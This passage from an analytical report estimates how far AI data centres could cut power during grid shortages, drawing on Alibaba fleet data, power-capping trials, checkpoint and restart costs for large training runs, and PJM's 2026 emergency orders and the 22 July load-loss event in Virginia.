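Li instead started with the jobs that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, ran on 155,410 GPUs in 17 clusters over 185 days. The records listed each job's type and priority and how busy its GPUs were. They contained no power readings, so Li estimated the power from published measurements of similar chips and jobs. By this estimate, the facilities drew an average of 55.8 MW, with a plausible range of about 46 to 69 MW.

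Li counted only low-priority jobs as work that the operator could drop at once, because Alibaba's system already allowed more important jobs to interrupt them. The calculation went as follows:

- GPUs running jobs used 29.4 MW on average.
- Low-priority jobs accounted for 6.0 MW of that.
- After a pause, their idle GPUs would still draw 2.4 MW.
- The immediate saving would therefore be about 3.55 MW, or 12.1% of the power used by the jobs and 6.35% of the power used by the facilities.

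The 3.55 MW is an average, but a grid operator needs to know how much of a reduction it can rely on. Li therefore calculated the reduction that the fleet could have sustained through every hour of an event, for 95% of possible starting times.

| Length of event | Dependable reduction | Share of average facility power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.51 MW | 4.5% |
| 4 hours | 2.32 MW | 4.2% |
| 8 hours | 2.16 MW | 3.9% |
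| 24 hours | 1.95 MW | 3.5% |

Longer events allow a smaller cut because the amount of low-priority work varies, and a longer event is more likely to include an hour with little of it. Pooling clusters raised the dependable four-hour reduction from 38% of the average saving for a typical single cluster to 66% for 13 clusters together. The pooled figure would have been higher if the clusters' low-priority work had not tended to rise and fall at the same time.

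These figures are upper limits on how much pausing low-priority work could cut power, because they assume that the operator can pause all of it immediately and keep the freed GPUs idle. If the operator could pause only half of it, the reductions would be half as large. The records also don't show whether the fleet had more or less low-priority work during grid shortages, when a reduction would be needed most.

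Delaying new high-priority jobs would have saved almost no additional power. Li found so few training and batch-inference jobs that had already waited at least an hour to start that delaying them would have saved only 0.008 MW on average. This figure reflects how Alibaba ran its fleet, and its users might have tolerated longer waits if Alibaba had asked them to.

*Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers* (Su, Du and Wang, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a smaller simulation, based on one day of records from an older Alibaba cluster with a demand of about 540 kW. Delaying the start of batch jobs reduced the cluster's power by 2% to 7% over 25 minutes in the afternoon, depending on how long the jobs could wait. Deeper cuts could not last as long. Under one limit on delays, the cluster could cut its power by 10 kW for 340 minutes but by 20 kW for only 120. The model did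 not allow running jobs to be paused or use power caps, so it probably understates the cluster's flexibility.

### Why the trials and the fleet differ

The Phoenix cluster cut its power by 25%, while Alibaba's fleet could have dropped work that used about 12% of its power. The figures differ mainly because the teams behind the trials chose their job mixes, whereas Li had to take Alibaba's jobs as they were. In Phoenix, between 56% and 100% of the GPUs ran jobs that could slow down. In Alibaba's fleet, low-priority work used only about a fifth of the power that went to jobs.

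Li also left out power caps, which can save power without stopping a job. High-priority training and batch inference used another 33% of the fleet's job power, or about 9.7 MW. If Alibaba had capped these jobs to cut their power by 30%, it would have saved another 2.9 MW. The total saving would have been about 6.5 MW, or 22% of the power used by jobs, which is close to the Phoenix result. But the caps would have slowed high-priority training, perhaps by a fifth or more.

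The percentages also have different bases. The 25% cut in Phoenix was a share of the power used by GPUs. In Alibaba's fleet, GPUs running jobs used a little over half of all facility power, so the same 25% cut would have reduced the facilities' draw by about 13%, or more if the cooling slowed down too. A site built mainly for training would probably use a larger share of its power for GPUs.

The trials better show what the equipment can do, but the fleet study is more useful to grid planners who want to know how much an operator could offer without slowing important work. Some grid studies treat 20% of a facility's load as interruptible. Li found that this assumption would have overstated the fleet's dependable reduction by a factor of 3.5 to 4.5. But the study covers only Alibaba, whose fleet served many online users. An AI developer that uses more of its computing for experiments might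 have more work it could drop.

An operator could deliver the whole reduction in Li's estimate without touching a high-priority frontier training run.

### From small clusters to a frontier run

None of these trials curtailed a frontier-scale training run. The largest training job in Phoenix used 64 GPUs, and the entire London cluster had 96, compared with roughly 98,000 in the Meta cluster that Salpekar and colleagues described. The computing equipment at New Carlisle has about 8,000 times the power of the London cluster.

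A larger run might respond differently to a power cap. If some chips slowed more than others under the same cap, the whole run would have to wait for the slowest. But a run that already spends much of its time waiting for data from other chips might lose less throughput than the index suggests. Cooling is another difficulty. EPRI points out that operators of a large site have to coordinate power, airflow and coolant across thousands of GPUs.

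Varun Sivaram of Emerald AI says in National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* that the approach used in London can work at much larger sites. The next big test is Aurora, a planned site in Virginia whose partners include EPRI, Emerald AI, NVIDIA and PJM. EPRI scheduled a demonstration there for late 2026 with nearly 100 MW of flexible AI load, about 770 times as much as in London. The demonstration should show whether the software can control power and cooling at that scale. It will show how reducing power affects a large training run only if the operators include such a run among the jobs they slow.

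## What training records show about stopping and resuming

Developers stop and restart their largest training runs several times a day, mostly because hardware fails. Their published records suggest that a planned stop loses little training time beyond the hours when the chips are off. Twenty stops of four hours each would take about 1% of a year's training time. However, these records mostly cover short interruptions, not frontier runs that stayed off for hours.

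### A planned stop, step by step

Suppose a company has agreed to stop a training run for four hours. It first lets every chip finish the current step, so that all copies of the model have the same parameters. A step takes about 20 seconds in Salpekar and colleagues' system at Meta.

The company then saves a checkpoint. According to *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), this normally takes 2 bytes per parameter for the working copy of the model's weights and 12 bytes for a more precise copy and the optimiser's running averages. The largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) has 405 billion parameters, so its checkpoint would be about 5.7 terabytes (TB). The checkpoint also includes the run's position in the training data and, according to *MoFa*, the seeds of its random-number generators. With these, the run can continue exactly where it stopped.

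Saving is fairly quick because every server writes its own part at the same time. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) analysed 55 days of data from a cluster that used 480 of its 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs at a time to train a 102-billion-parameter model. Lablup makes the software that managed the cluster. Each save copied about 1.3 TB from the GPUs to the servers' ordinary memory and then to shared storage. A save took 18 to 32 seconds, judging by the bursts of writing to storage.

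Once the checkpoint is stored, the company can leave the chips idle or switch them off. Idle chips keep the model in memory, which should avoid most of the restart work. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing the power use of training clusters, an NVIDIA H100 draws about 80% less power when it stops computing, so chips that draw 500 MW while training would draw about 100 MW while idle. The company would also have to change some software settings, because a widely used communication library treats ten minutes without communication as a failure.

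Switching the chips off cuts the remaining power use but erases their memory. According to *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), when a run restarts, the servers usually start their software, rebuild the network links between the GPUs and load the saved state, mostly one step at a time. The table gives the times that Meta and Lablup measured.

| Step in a restart | Time | Where |
|---|---|---|
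| Get machines from the scheduler | Up to 5 minutes | Meta |
| Rebuild the network links | 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs, about 200 seconds with 98,000 | Meta |
| Load the checkpoint and training data | 33 minutes on average | Lablup, 480 GPUs |
| Run the first training step | Up to several minutes | Meta |

Meta took up to 10 minutes to fully restart a run on about 100,000 GPUs. Loading alone took Lablup much longer, with about 500 GPUs. Each of Lablup's servers loaded about 200 gigabytes, including training data, and their requests queued up. The storage system averaged only 21.5% of its maximum reading speed. Restart time therefore depends heavily on how a company sets up its storage, not only on the size of the run.

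A planned stop should be easier to handle than a failure, because the company doesn't have to discover that something has gone wrong and may be able to reserve the same machines instead of finding replacements.

### How often large runs already stop

Meta's 2024 Llama 3 training run, which used 16,384 GPUs, had 47 planned interruptions and 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*. The failures alone happened about once every three hours. Twenty planned stops a year would be no more than the number of interruptions this run averaged in two and a half days.

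Even so, Meta spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, according to a passage of the Llama 3 paper that Glenn Lockwood quotes in his notes on the reliability of large computers. The 466 interruptions therefore took up less than 10% of the 54 days, or less than 130 hours. That is an average of less than 17 minutes each, including the time spent repeating lost work and restarting.

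A later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, compared with about four for Llama 3. Salpekar and colleagues report that between 95% and 97% of its time went to effective training. If each server held eight GPUs, the run would have had about nine interruptions a day and lost roughly five to eight minutes to each.

Smaller organisations may lose more work each time training stops. In Lablup's record, 23 training sessions ended abnormally in 1,294 hours of training, or one every 56 hours. Each lost an average of 0.98 hours of work, for a total of 22.6 hours, or 1.7% of the training time. Saving checkpoints took only 0.22% to 0.61%.

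Restarting the run often took longer than repeating the lost work. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when the software's automatic retry succeeded and 3.3 hours when staff restarted the run. One manual recovery took 53 hours. Some of the longer delays happened at night or on weekends, when nobody was there to respond. A company that knows when a curtailment will end can have its staff ready, so planned stops would probably cause shorter delays.

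The records still show that restarts do not always work the first time. Of 104 sessions that staff started by hand, only 13 reached training. Many of the automatic retries failed because of software or network faults that another attempt could not fix, and one series of retries failed 30 times in a row.

### How often to save

A developer has to balance the time it spends saving against the work it would lose in a failure. If a save takes δ and the run saves once every T, saving takes up a fraction δ/T of the time. A failure at a random moment destroys half an interval of work on average, so with a failure every M, the run loses a further fraction T/(2M):

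wasted share ≈ δ/T + T/(2M)

Saving more often increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the Young/Daly interval:

T = √(2δM)

With a 30-second save and a failure every three hours (10,800 seconds), the interval between saves is √(2 × 30 × 10,800) ≈ 805 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Saving and repeated work would each take about 3.7% of the time, not counting restarts.

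Failures on Lablup's cluster were much rarer and its saves took as little as 18 seconds, so the formula gives an interval of about 45 minutes between saves. In the longest phase of training, the actual interval was 133.5 minutes, and 2.2% of the time was lost, compared with about 1.3% at the optimum. In a later phase, the interval was 81.5 minutes, close to the optimum of 58, and the time lost was within 0.1 percentage points of the minimum. The formula assumes that failures are equally likely at any moment, which is only roughly true.

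It also leaves out restart time. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARe*, use a version that includes it. If R is the time a restart takes, the interval that keeps the system training for the largest share of the time is:

T = δ + √(δ² + 2δ(M + R))

With a 20-minute restart, the interval between saves in the three-hour example rises from about 13 minutes to 15. Restart time has little effect on how often to save, but it adds to the time lost at every stop.

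A company that receives notice of a curtailment can save its training progress just before it stops, however often it normally saves, so that it loses no completed work.

### Runs above 100,000 GPUs

Larger runs fail more often because they have more parts. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. If each restart took ten minutes, only eight of every 18 minutes (44%) would go to training.

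Other estimates are less severe. Lee and colleagues extrapolate from Llama 3 and estimate a failure every 30 minutes with 96,000 GPUs. If the failure rate per server from Meta's 32,000-GPU run held at this scale, failures would occur about every 50 minutes, and the same ten-minute restart would leave 80% of the time for training. But for 600,000 GPUs, Lee and colleagues project a failure every five minutes and restarts that might take more than an hour.

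Developers of such runs therefore need faster recovery whether or not the grid ever curtails them. Meta's system addresses this by letting the other replicas keep training when one fails. In the full-scale test, shutting down one of the 12 replicas paused the others for about three minutes, and its return delayed them by about another 100 seconds. The team estimates that the system would raise effective training time from 44% to 80%.

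Replicas switched off in a power shortage would be missing from training for hours, which might harm the model. Salpekar and colleagues tested long absences on a much smaller run of 256 GPUs by removing one to three replicas for up to 4,000 steps. The model's progress fluctuated but ended up indistinguishable from that of an uninterrupted run that had seen the same amount of data. At 20 seconds a step, 4,000 steps would take about 22 hours, longer than the 16-hour shortages in the PJM planning study.

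Zhao and colleagues instead shortened the restart, reducing recovery on 128 GPUs from about 1,000 seconds to 29. After every training step, their system copies the parts of the state that exist nowhere else into the memory of a neighbouring server, using idle network capacity. It also uses a simpler method to set up the network and loads the model while the links are still forming.

These gains would only partly carry over to a power shortage. If the company switched off the whole site, the copies in neighbouring servers would be lost along with the originals, and the run would have to load everything from storage, though the simpler network setup would still help. Lee and colleagues' own method has a similar limit. It spreads duplicate work across the cluster so that surviving servers can cover for scattered failures, but a full shutdown would leave no surviving servers.

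### The cost of a year of curtailment

If a company stops a run completely for four hours, twenty times a year, and needs 20 minutes to restart each time, the cost is:

- time switched off: 20 × 4 hours = 80 hours
- time restarting: 20 × 20 minutes = 6.7 hours
- total: 86.7 hours out of 8,760, or about 1% of the year

At the revenue assumed in the PJM planning study, about $457,000 an hour for a 500 MW site, the twenty stops would cost about $40 million, including about $3 million for the restarts.

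The result depends much more on the number and length of the stops than on the exact restart time, unless restarts go badly wrong. The table shows the result under different assumptions.

| Full stops in a year | Restart time | Hours lost | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 stops of 4 hours | 20 minutes | 87 | 1.0% |
| 20 stops of 4 hours | 33 minutes, Lablup's average loading time | 91 | 1.0% |
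| 20 stops of 4 hours | 3.3 hours, Lablup's median downtime with manual recovery | 146 | 1.7% |
| 84 stops of 2.1 hours | 20 minutes | 205 | 2.3% |
| One 4-hour stop every day | 20 minutes | 1,582 | 18% |

The row with 84 stops corresponds to the Duke study's 0.5% scenario. Most of those cuts are shallow, so a company that stopped the whole run every time would lose more than four times as much training as the cuts required. It would lose less by slowing the chips with power caps and stopping completely only for the deepest cuts. The daily stops are closer to what might happen under SPP's proposed price-triggered service.

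A particular model could be delayed by more than the annual average, because shortages tend to come in hot or cold spells. A 90-day run under way during all twenty stops would finish 3.6 days late, a delay of about 4%.

### When the power fails without warning

A sudden loss of power also destroys the work done since the last checkpoint in durable storage. Meta's system normally saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, so a sudden cut would destroy about 17 minutes of work on average and 33 at worst. Lablup's average loss of 0.98 hours is a reasonable guide for a company that saves less often. Twenty sudden cuts a year, each destroying an hour of work, would add another 0.2% of the year to the time lost.

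Some of the newest checkpoint systems are more exposed to a power cut than to an ordinary failure. Han and colleagues' system keeps recent copies in each server's own memory and in that of a neighbour in the same rack. A software crash leaves the server's own copy intact, and if the server fails, the neighbour still has one. If the whole rack loses power, both copies are lost and only those in remote storage remain. Han and colleagues accept this because copying to a nearby server is faster and rack failures are very rare, though they might be less rare at a site whose utility can disconnect it.

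On the published timings, a company needs less than a minute's notice to avoid losing work, because finishing a step takes 20 seconds and saving a checkpoint takes 30. Even PJM's proposed five-minute deadline would leave enough time. If the site were disconnected unexpectedly, a battery that could power it for a few minutes would also be enough, since it would only need to last until the checkpoint reached storage.

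### Swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts

The chips in a synchronous run all start and stop computing together, so their total power draw rises and falls in every training step. They draw close to full power while they calculate and much less while they exchange results. These swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts in large runs, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA.

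The Llama 3 paper, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, reports that power use changed instantly by tens of megawatts when all the GPUs waited for a checkpoint or the whole job started or stopped. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts the rate of change at tens to hundreds of megawatts per second for today's largest clusters.

Power plants cannot follow changes this fast. If demand jumps, generators can take between one and 90 minutes to respond, according to NVIDIA. If it drops, they are suddenly producing more power than customers are using. Repeated swings in demand can also cause growing oscillations if they match a natural frequency of the grid or its equipment. Choukse and colleagues found that the swings in one large training job were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. This range overlaps with the frequencies at which long transmission lines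 can resonate (below one cycle per second) and those at which neighbouring generators can (about 1 to 2.5).

In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida caused a power oscillation of about 200 MW at its source, which ended only when the unit went offline. The oscillation did no serious damage, but Choukse and colleagues point out that a large training job could produce bigger swings.

Utilities may therefore limit how fast a site's load can rise or fall. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) describes a limit set as a share of the site's contracted capacity per second. If every rack keeps to the same share of its own rated power, the cluster complies.

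Companies have three main ways to smooth the power, and each has a drawback.

- **Filler work.** Software can give the chips pointless calculations whenever their power would otherwise drop. Microsoft's version slowed training by less than 5%, but it wasted energy and took up a considerable number of ordinary processors. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that software of this type completely removed the training pulses from a large cluster's power use.
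- **Chip settings.** NVIDIA's GB200 chips let an operator set how fast power may rise and fall, a minimum level while a job is running, and how long to stay there after work stops. In a simulation with the minimum at 90% of the chip's rated power, energy use rose by 10.5%.
- **Batteries or capacitors in the racks.** These waste little energy and can absorb the swings within each step. Starting or stopping a whole run takes far more storage, which is expensive for something that happens rarely.

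Choukse and colleagues recommend using energy storage for the frequent power swings and chip settings or software for the ramps at the start and end of a run. Smoothing can also delay recovery. When a failure stalled all the GPUs in Meta's large test, the power smoother added 45 seconds to the pause, though the team says it has since found a way to prevent this.

For a planned stop, the company could lower the chips' power caps in stages while the run continued at reduced speed. It would save the checkpoint near the end of the ramp, when the remaining drop in power was small. Under SPP's routine ramp limit, a 500 MW run would need 25 minutes to ramp down and another 25 to ramp back up. The ramp back up also matters to the grid, because supply may still be tight when the curtailment ends.

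Grid operators could also prepare for checkpoints if they knew when to expect them. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI company send the grid operator its planned power use and the periods in which a checkpoint might occur, without having to reveal what it is training. The scheme was tested only on simulated grids, but the paper cites a NERC measurement from a real 200 MW training site. The power of one 50 MW block there changed at a rate of 1.9 times its base power per second for about a quarter of a second. If the base was 50 MW, the change was about 24 MW.

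### Training only when power is available

A company with several sites might move a run between them instead of stopping it. Wiesner, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed LLM Pretraining During Renewable Curtailment Windows*, tested this with a 561-million-parameter language model and three sites of four NVIDIA A100 GPUs each. "Curtailment" in their title refers to wind and solar plants cutting their output because the grid cannot use it all. The sites trained when clean power was in surplus, whereas a curtailable grid connection would require them to pause when power was short.

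The team replayed grid data from January 2026 for California, Texas and South Australia. If only one region had a surplus, its site trained alone. If two did, their sites trained separately for ten minutes, sent their models to a central server, and continued from an average of the two. If no region had a surplus, the run paused. Before a site shut down, it finished its current batch of work and uploaded its progress.

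| Method | Time | Best perplexity (lower is better) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, running continuously | 17.8 hours | 14.7 | 36.0 kWh |
| Two sites, running continuously | 11.1 hours | 15.2 | 36.1 kWh |
| Sites running only during surpluses | 14.6 hours | 14.6 | 37.7 kWh |

The intermittent run had about the same perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) as the continuous run on a single site, but used about 5% more energy. It finished sooner because two sites were sometimes training at once. Exchanging models and restarting software took about 115 seconds of each ten-minute round, leaving about 80% of the time for training.

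The experiment is good evidence that a small model can be stopped and moved repeatedly without damage, but much weaker evidence about the overhead at a larger scale. The biggest version of Llama 3 has about 720 times as many parameters to send between sites as the model tested, and Wiesner and colleagues cite successful training of this general type only up to 7 billion parameters. They also chose regions with frequent power surpluses, although a fourth region, Germany, had none during the test. Four of the six authors work at Exalsius, whose software controlled the sites.

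Rare shortages would suit the method better than brief surpluses. A site that lost power for 80 hours a year would be available for the other 8,680, so a company could average the models much less often. If the company had enough spare chips elsewhere, the run might barely slow down when one site stopped.

### Costs without public measurements at frontier scale

The published restart times for 100,000 GPUs come from recoveries after failures, when most of the chips still had power. Salpekar and colleagues tested continuing through a failure at full scale only once, and say that large experiments are too expensive to repeat. Their figures do not cover restarting a cluster of that size after several hours completely off, with its cooling stopped and its chips cold.

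Restarting might also cause failures. Lablup recorded how long the session had been running at each of ten GPU failures, and three came within two hours of the start. At the average rate of one failure every 56 hours, fewer would be expected by chance. But two of the three involved the same server on the same day, so a single bad machine may explain most of the pattern. If repeated cooling and heating wears out the hardware, a calculation of lost hours would not include that damage.

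The records from Llama 3 and Lablup's cluster cover only pretraining, so reinforcement learning needs its own measurements. A reinforcement learning restart has to load a checkpoint and bring back the servers that generate the model's attempts at each task, according to *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025). Restart times grow with the number of GPUs, and some systems lose the attempts in progress. Losing long attempts, such as software tasks that take many steps, would waste the most computation.

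Some problems also appear only at full scale. When the team on Lablup's cluster first moved to 60 servers, loading the training data took more than eight hours, although tests on two to four servers had gone smoothly. The servers made so many small requests that they overwhelmed the storage system. Changes to the files and the storage software cut the loading time to less than eight minutes. A company might discover a similar fault only when it first tried to restart a 100,000-GPU run after a complete shutdown.

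## What happened in the emergencies of 2026

The US Energy Department gave PJM temporary authority to move data centres onto their own generators in January, May, June, July and October 2026. PJM did not use this authority in any of the emergencies up to the end of July, and it is unclear whether it did in October. Data centres in Virginia did drop about 3,800 MW of demand without warning on 22 July, but this was an accident triggered by a routine fault on one power line.

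### Section 202(c) and the backup orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act applies when the Energy Secretary finds an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of electricity, power plants or lines. He may then order whatever "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" he thinks will best meet the emergency. Ari Peskoe of Harvard explains in *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* (Hoplamazian, 2026) that the Energy Department has generally used these orders to let power plants run as much as they can, exempt from the usual pollution rules.

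In January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright extended the practice to customers' own generators. He asked grid operators to prepare to use backup power at data centres during a winter storm, and issued the first such order for PJM on 26 January. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), issued in May, contains the main terms:

- PJM may direct backup generators and batteries at data centres and other large sites to run, but only as a last resort before or during a level 3 emergency alert.
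- Hospitals, emergency call centres, air traffic control, water plants, gas pipelines and similar facilities are exempt.
- PJM must tell the department within a day if it has directed any generators to run, and list them.

In its June application, *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026), PJM defined large loads as sites with a peak demand of at least 50 MW and planned to have them on backup power within 15 minutes. It also asked the department to confirm that utilities could disconnect a site from the grid to carry out the order.

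| Order in force | What prompted it | Did PJM order sites onto backup power? |
|---|---|---|
| 26–31 January | Winter storm | No |
| 18–20 May | Unusual heat during spring maintenance | No |
| 30 June–7 July, including an extension | Record demand in a heat wave | No, but it issued two warnings |
| 14–21 July | A second heat wave | No |
| 13–16 October | Warm weather during autumn maintenance | Unclear |

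The orders apply directly to customers' equipment, so the Energy Secretary has, for a few days at a time, used an authority over data centres that PJM could not write into its tariff.

In September, the federal appeals court in Washington read section 202(c) narrowly and struck down an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant from closing. The court called the law "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop", according to Hayek (2026) in *Energy Department Orders PJM To Dispatch Units, Backup Power Through Mid-October*. The ruling probably does not threaten the backup orders, because a three-day order that a grid operator requests during a heat wave fits that description much better.

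### Shortages in May and October

Two of the emergencies came in spring and autumn, when power companies take plants offline for maintenance. PJM expected to have less than 5.8 GW of reserves at the 18 May peak, with more than 40 GW of plants out for planned work, according to *PJM gets emergency approval to curtail data centers, large loads* (2026). That day it called on demand response around Baltimore and Washington and in Dominion's area, which covers much of Virginia. This relieved local lines and saved some generators' limited running hours for the hotter days ahead.

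In October, PJM forecast demand of about 111.5 GW, a third below its July record. But Infobae's *EEUU declaró la emergencia eléctrica en 13 estados y Washington D.C* (2026) reports that 61.6 GW of generation was out of service, companies were working on transmission lines, and neighbouring grids could send only limited power. PJM expected to come within 900 MW of its minimum reserve margin on 14 October.

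These emergencies show a weakness in the Duke study's estimates of curtailment. The study compares demand only with past seasonal peaks, so its method would show PJM with tens of gigawatts to spare in October. A curtailable data centre might therefore face cuts in mild months that the study treats as safe, as well as on the hottest and coldest days.

PJM applied for the October order two days after FERC rejected its plan to cut new data centres first. The order covered both old and new sites. PJM also issued a maximum generation alert, which according to T&D World did not require customers to do anything. There appears to be no public account of whether PJM went further.

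### How close PJM came on 2 July

The closest call with a published record was the evening of Thursday 2 July. PJM (2026) logged the steps it took that day.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 11:30 am | Demand response from customers who need two hours' notice |
| 12:30 pm | Demand response from customers who need one hour |
| 3:45 pm | Demand response from customers who need 30 minutes |
| 5:00 pm | Emergency demand response and a level 2 emergency alert |
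| 5:18 pm | Maximum generation in the Mid-Atlantic and Dominion areas |
| 5:32 pm | Warning to large loads in those areas that they might have to switch to backup power |
| 5:36 pm | All available plants around Baltimore, Washington and in Dominion's area to full output |
| 8:20 pm | The backup warning ends |

Demand peaked at 162,713 MW at 5:55 pm. Without the reductions, it would have reached a record hourly average of 168,158 MW, according to preliminary figures in *June Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026). About 18,400 MW of generation was out of service, compared with 12,800 MW in a normal summer. PJM expected demand response to provide about 6,113 MW, but this figure came from the companies that manage the programmes, before they had submitted any meter data.

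On 3 July, PJM issued a second backup warning, this time only for Dominion's area, from 5:22 to 7:50 pm.

PJM's *Request for Extension of Existing Emergency Order No. 202-26-33* (2026), sent that day, said that PJM had been close to ordering sites onto backup power the previous evening "if certain system contingencies were to have arisen", meaning events such as the loss of another line or power plant. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) left out this qualification and said that conditions had "nearly compelled" PJM to act. PJM's version is more cautious, since it implies that something else would have had to fail first.

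The regional reliability body's review confirms that PJM never took the final step (Hanson (2026), in *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*). In late July, PJM told Hoplamazian that none of its orders so far had required a data centre or other large user to move to backup power. SPP had received the same authority that month and had not used it either.

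PJM relied much more on power plants. Under a companion order, 94 generating units at 17 plants ran past their permit limits for a total of 1,107 hours during the first heat wave. The second heat wave was easier to manage because wildfire smoke kept temperatures below the forecast, and PJM's emergency steps went no further than alerts and a voltage warning (Dajewski, 2026, *July Hot Weather Operations*). During that heat wave, 23 units still ran past their limits.

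The two backup warnings lasted 5 hours and 16 minutes in total. If PJM had ordered sites off the grid for that whole time and one site's generators had failed to start, a training run there would have lost a little over five hours, plus the time needed to restart twice. With 15 minutes' notice, the company could have saved a checkpoint before each shutdown.

### Leaving the grid without stopping the chips

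If PJM had given the order and the generators had worked, no training run would have needed to stop. Batteries in a data centre's uninterruptible power supply take over the instant grid power fails, and can power the computers until the generators are running. In its application, PJM described the aim as large loads relying on their own generators "rather than grid power".

The orders also cover only sites that have backup power. A company might build a training site without generators, since a training run can tolerate a stop better than a service with users waiting. Such a site would have to stop computing if it lost grid power, but the orders would not apply to it. A site whose generators cover only part of its demand would have to cut the computing they could not power if the utility disconnected it completely.

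During the July heat wave, on 3 July, a resident photographed dark smoke over a Digital Realty site in Ashburn, Virginia, where diesel generators were running. The company told Business Insider that it had turned them on as part of PJM's demand-response programme (*Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center*, 2026). The site reduced its load on the grid by burning diesel, even without a federal order, and nothing in the company's explanation suggests that it turned off any computers. Only about 5% of the participants in PJM's demand-response programmes are data centres.

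The evidence from other states is thinner:

- **Florida.** Customers did use their backup generators under a federal order on 2 February. More than 100 organisations supplied about 300 MW, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms* (2026). The fact sheet, which is openly promotional, mentions hundreds of Publix grocery stores but no data centres that took part.
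- **Texas.** ERCOT received a similar order in January, but nobody publicly reported a measured reduction at data centres, according to Nieboer, in *As the ice melts*. About 3 GW of demand in West Texas did disappear as power prices rose, so those customers were apparently responding to the price.
- **Virginia.** The state's environmental regulator did not know how many diesel generators ran during the January storm, because sites do not have to report it, according to *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators*. Some data centres may have switched voluntarily.

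### The accident of 22 July

At 7:56 am on 22 July, part of a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia pulled free from its fitting. Dominion's preliminary findings, which accompany *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), attribute the failure to overheating from badly tightened bolts. The protection equipment worked as designed and cleared the fault within about a twentieth of a second. It then tried several times to switch the line back on, clearing the fault again each time.

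Within 24 seconds of the first fault, data centres had moved 2,970 MW of demand to backup power. Losing so much demand raised the grid's voltage, and just over a minute later another 1,099 MW left the grid. Together, these losses slightly exceed PJM's estimate of 3,800 MW for the whole event, and all three figures are preliminary. Dominion measured a fall in demand in its area from 17,448 MW to 13,579 MW, or 22%.

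The grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 cycles per second to 60.092. PJM reduced the output of power plants and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, less than the 30 that NERC allows. The data centres moved their demand back to the grid within half an hour.

It was the largest event of this kind PJM has experienced. Data centres in Dominion's area had dropped about 1,500 MW of demand on 10 July 2024 and again on 17 February 2025. NS Energy's *NERC on Data Centres and Grid Voltage Disturbances* reports that in the first event, a failed lightning arrester and the line's automatic attempts to reconnect caused six faults in 82 seconds, the longest lasting 66 milliseconds. NERC found that all of the lost demand came from data centres and that their own equipment had disconnected it. The grid frequency rose about half as far as in 2026.

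In demand response, the grid operator decides when customers reduce their demand and when they can restore it. Grid Status' *Byte Blackouts* points out that in the 2024 event the data centres made both decisions, and describes their demand as, in one sense, "overly flexible".

The computers in these buildings presumably kept running throughout, since the backup systems are there to keep them on, but the grid measurements cannot confirm this. The 2026 event is also weak evidence about AI training, because the two clusters of data centres involved carry a great deal of ordinary internet traffic (70% of the world's, according to Dominion).

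### Why abrupt shutdowns endanger the grid

When a large data centre suddenly disconnects, the surplus generation raises the grid's frequency. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. PJM warns that spikes in either can damage equipment or cause further disturbances. According to NERC, grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but not for an equally large loss of demand.

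The second wave of data centres disconnected on 22 July because the first had raised the voltage. If the first wave had been larger, the disturbance could have spread further. The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026) explains that the more demand drops at once, the harder it is for an operator to take enough supply offline before power plants are damaged.

A government could cause the same problem by ordering several large AI sites to shut down at once. Four sites, each with as much computing power as New Carlisle, would together drop slightly more demand than PJM lost on 22 July, and OpenAI's planned Georgia campus could drop almost as much by itself. A gradual shutdown would be much safer. On 22 July, nearly all of the 3,800 MW disappeared in about 90 seconds. Spread over an hour, the same loss would come to about 63 MW per minute, which a grid operator could plan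 for if it had notice.

Cutting the power at the utility's breaker would be a particularly poor way to carry out an abrupt order, because the grid would lose the site's whole load at once and a site with working generators could keep training.

Regulators are trying to make data centres less likely to disconnect by accident. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said data centres are too sensitive to voltage and disconnect too early. On 16 July, six days before the accident, FERC ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable reliability standards for data centres and similar loads by the end of 2026. This first set will not include minimum requirements for staying connected during grid disturbances (ride-through), which PJM expects in 2027. Until then, another ordinary fault could cause a similar drop, except in places with their own rules, such as Texas.

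### Has a shortage ever stopped a training run?

There appears to be no public record of a company slowing or stopping a particular training run in a real power shortage. The closest case is Google's 2024 demonstration in Nebraska, but Google did not identify a large training run among the machine-learning work it reduced.

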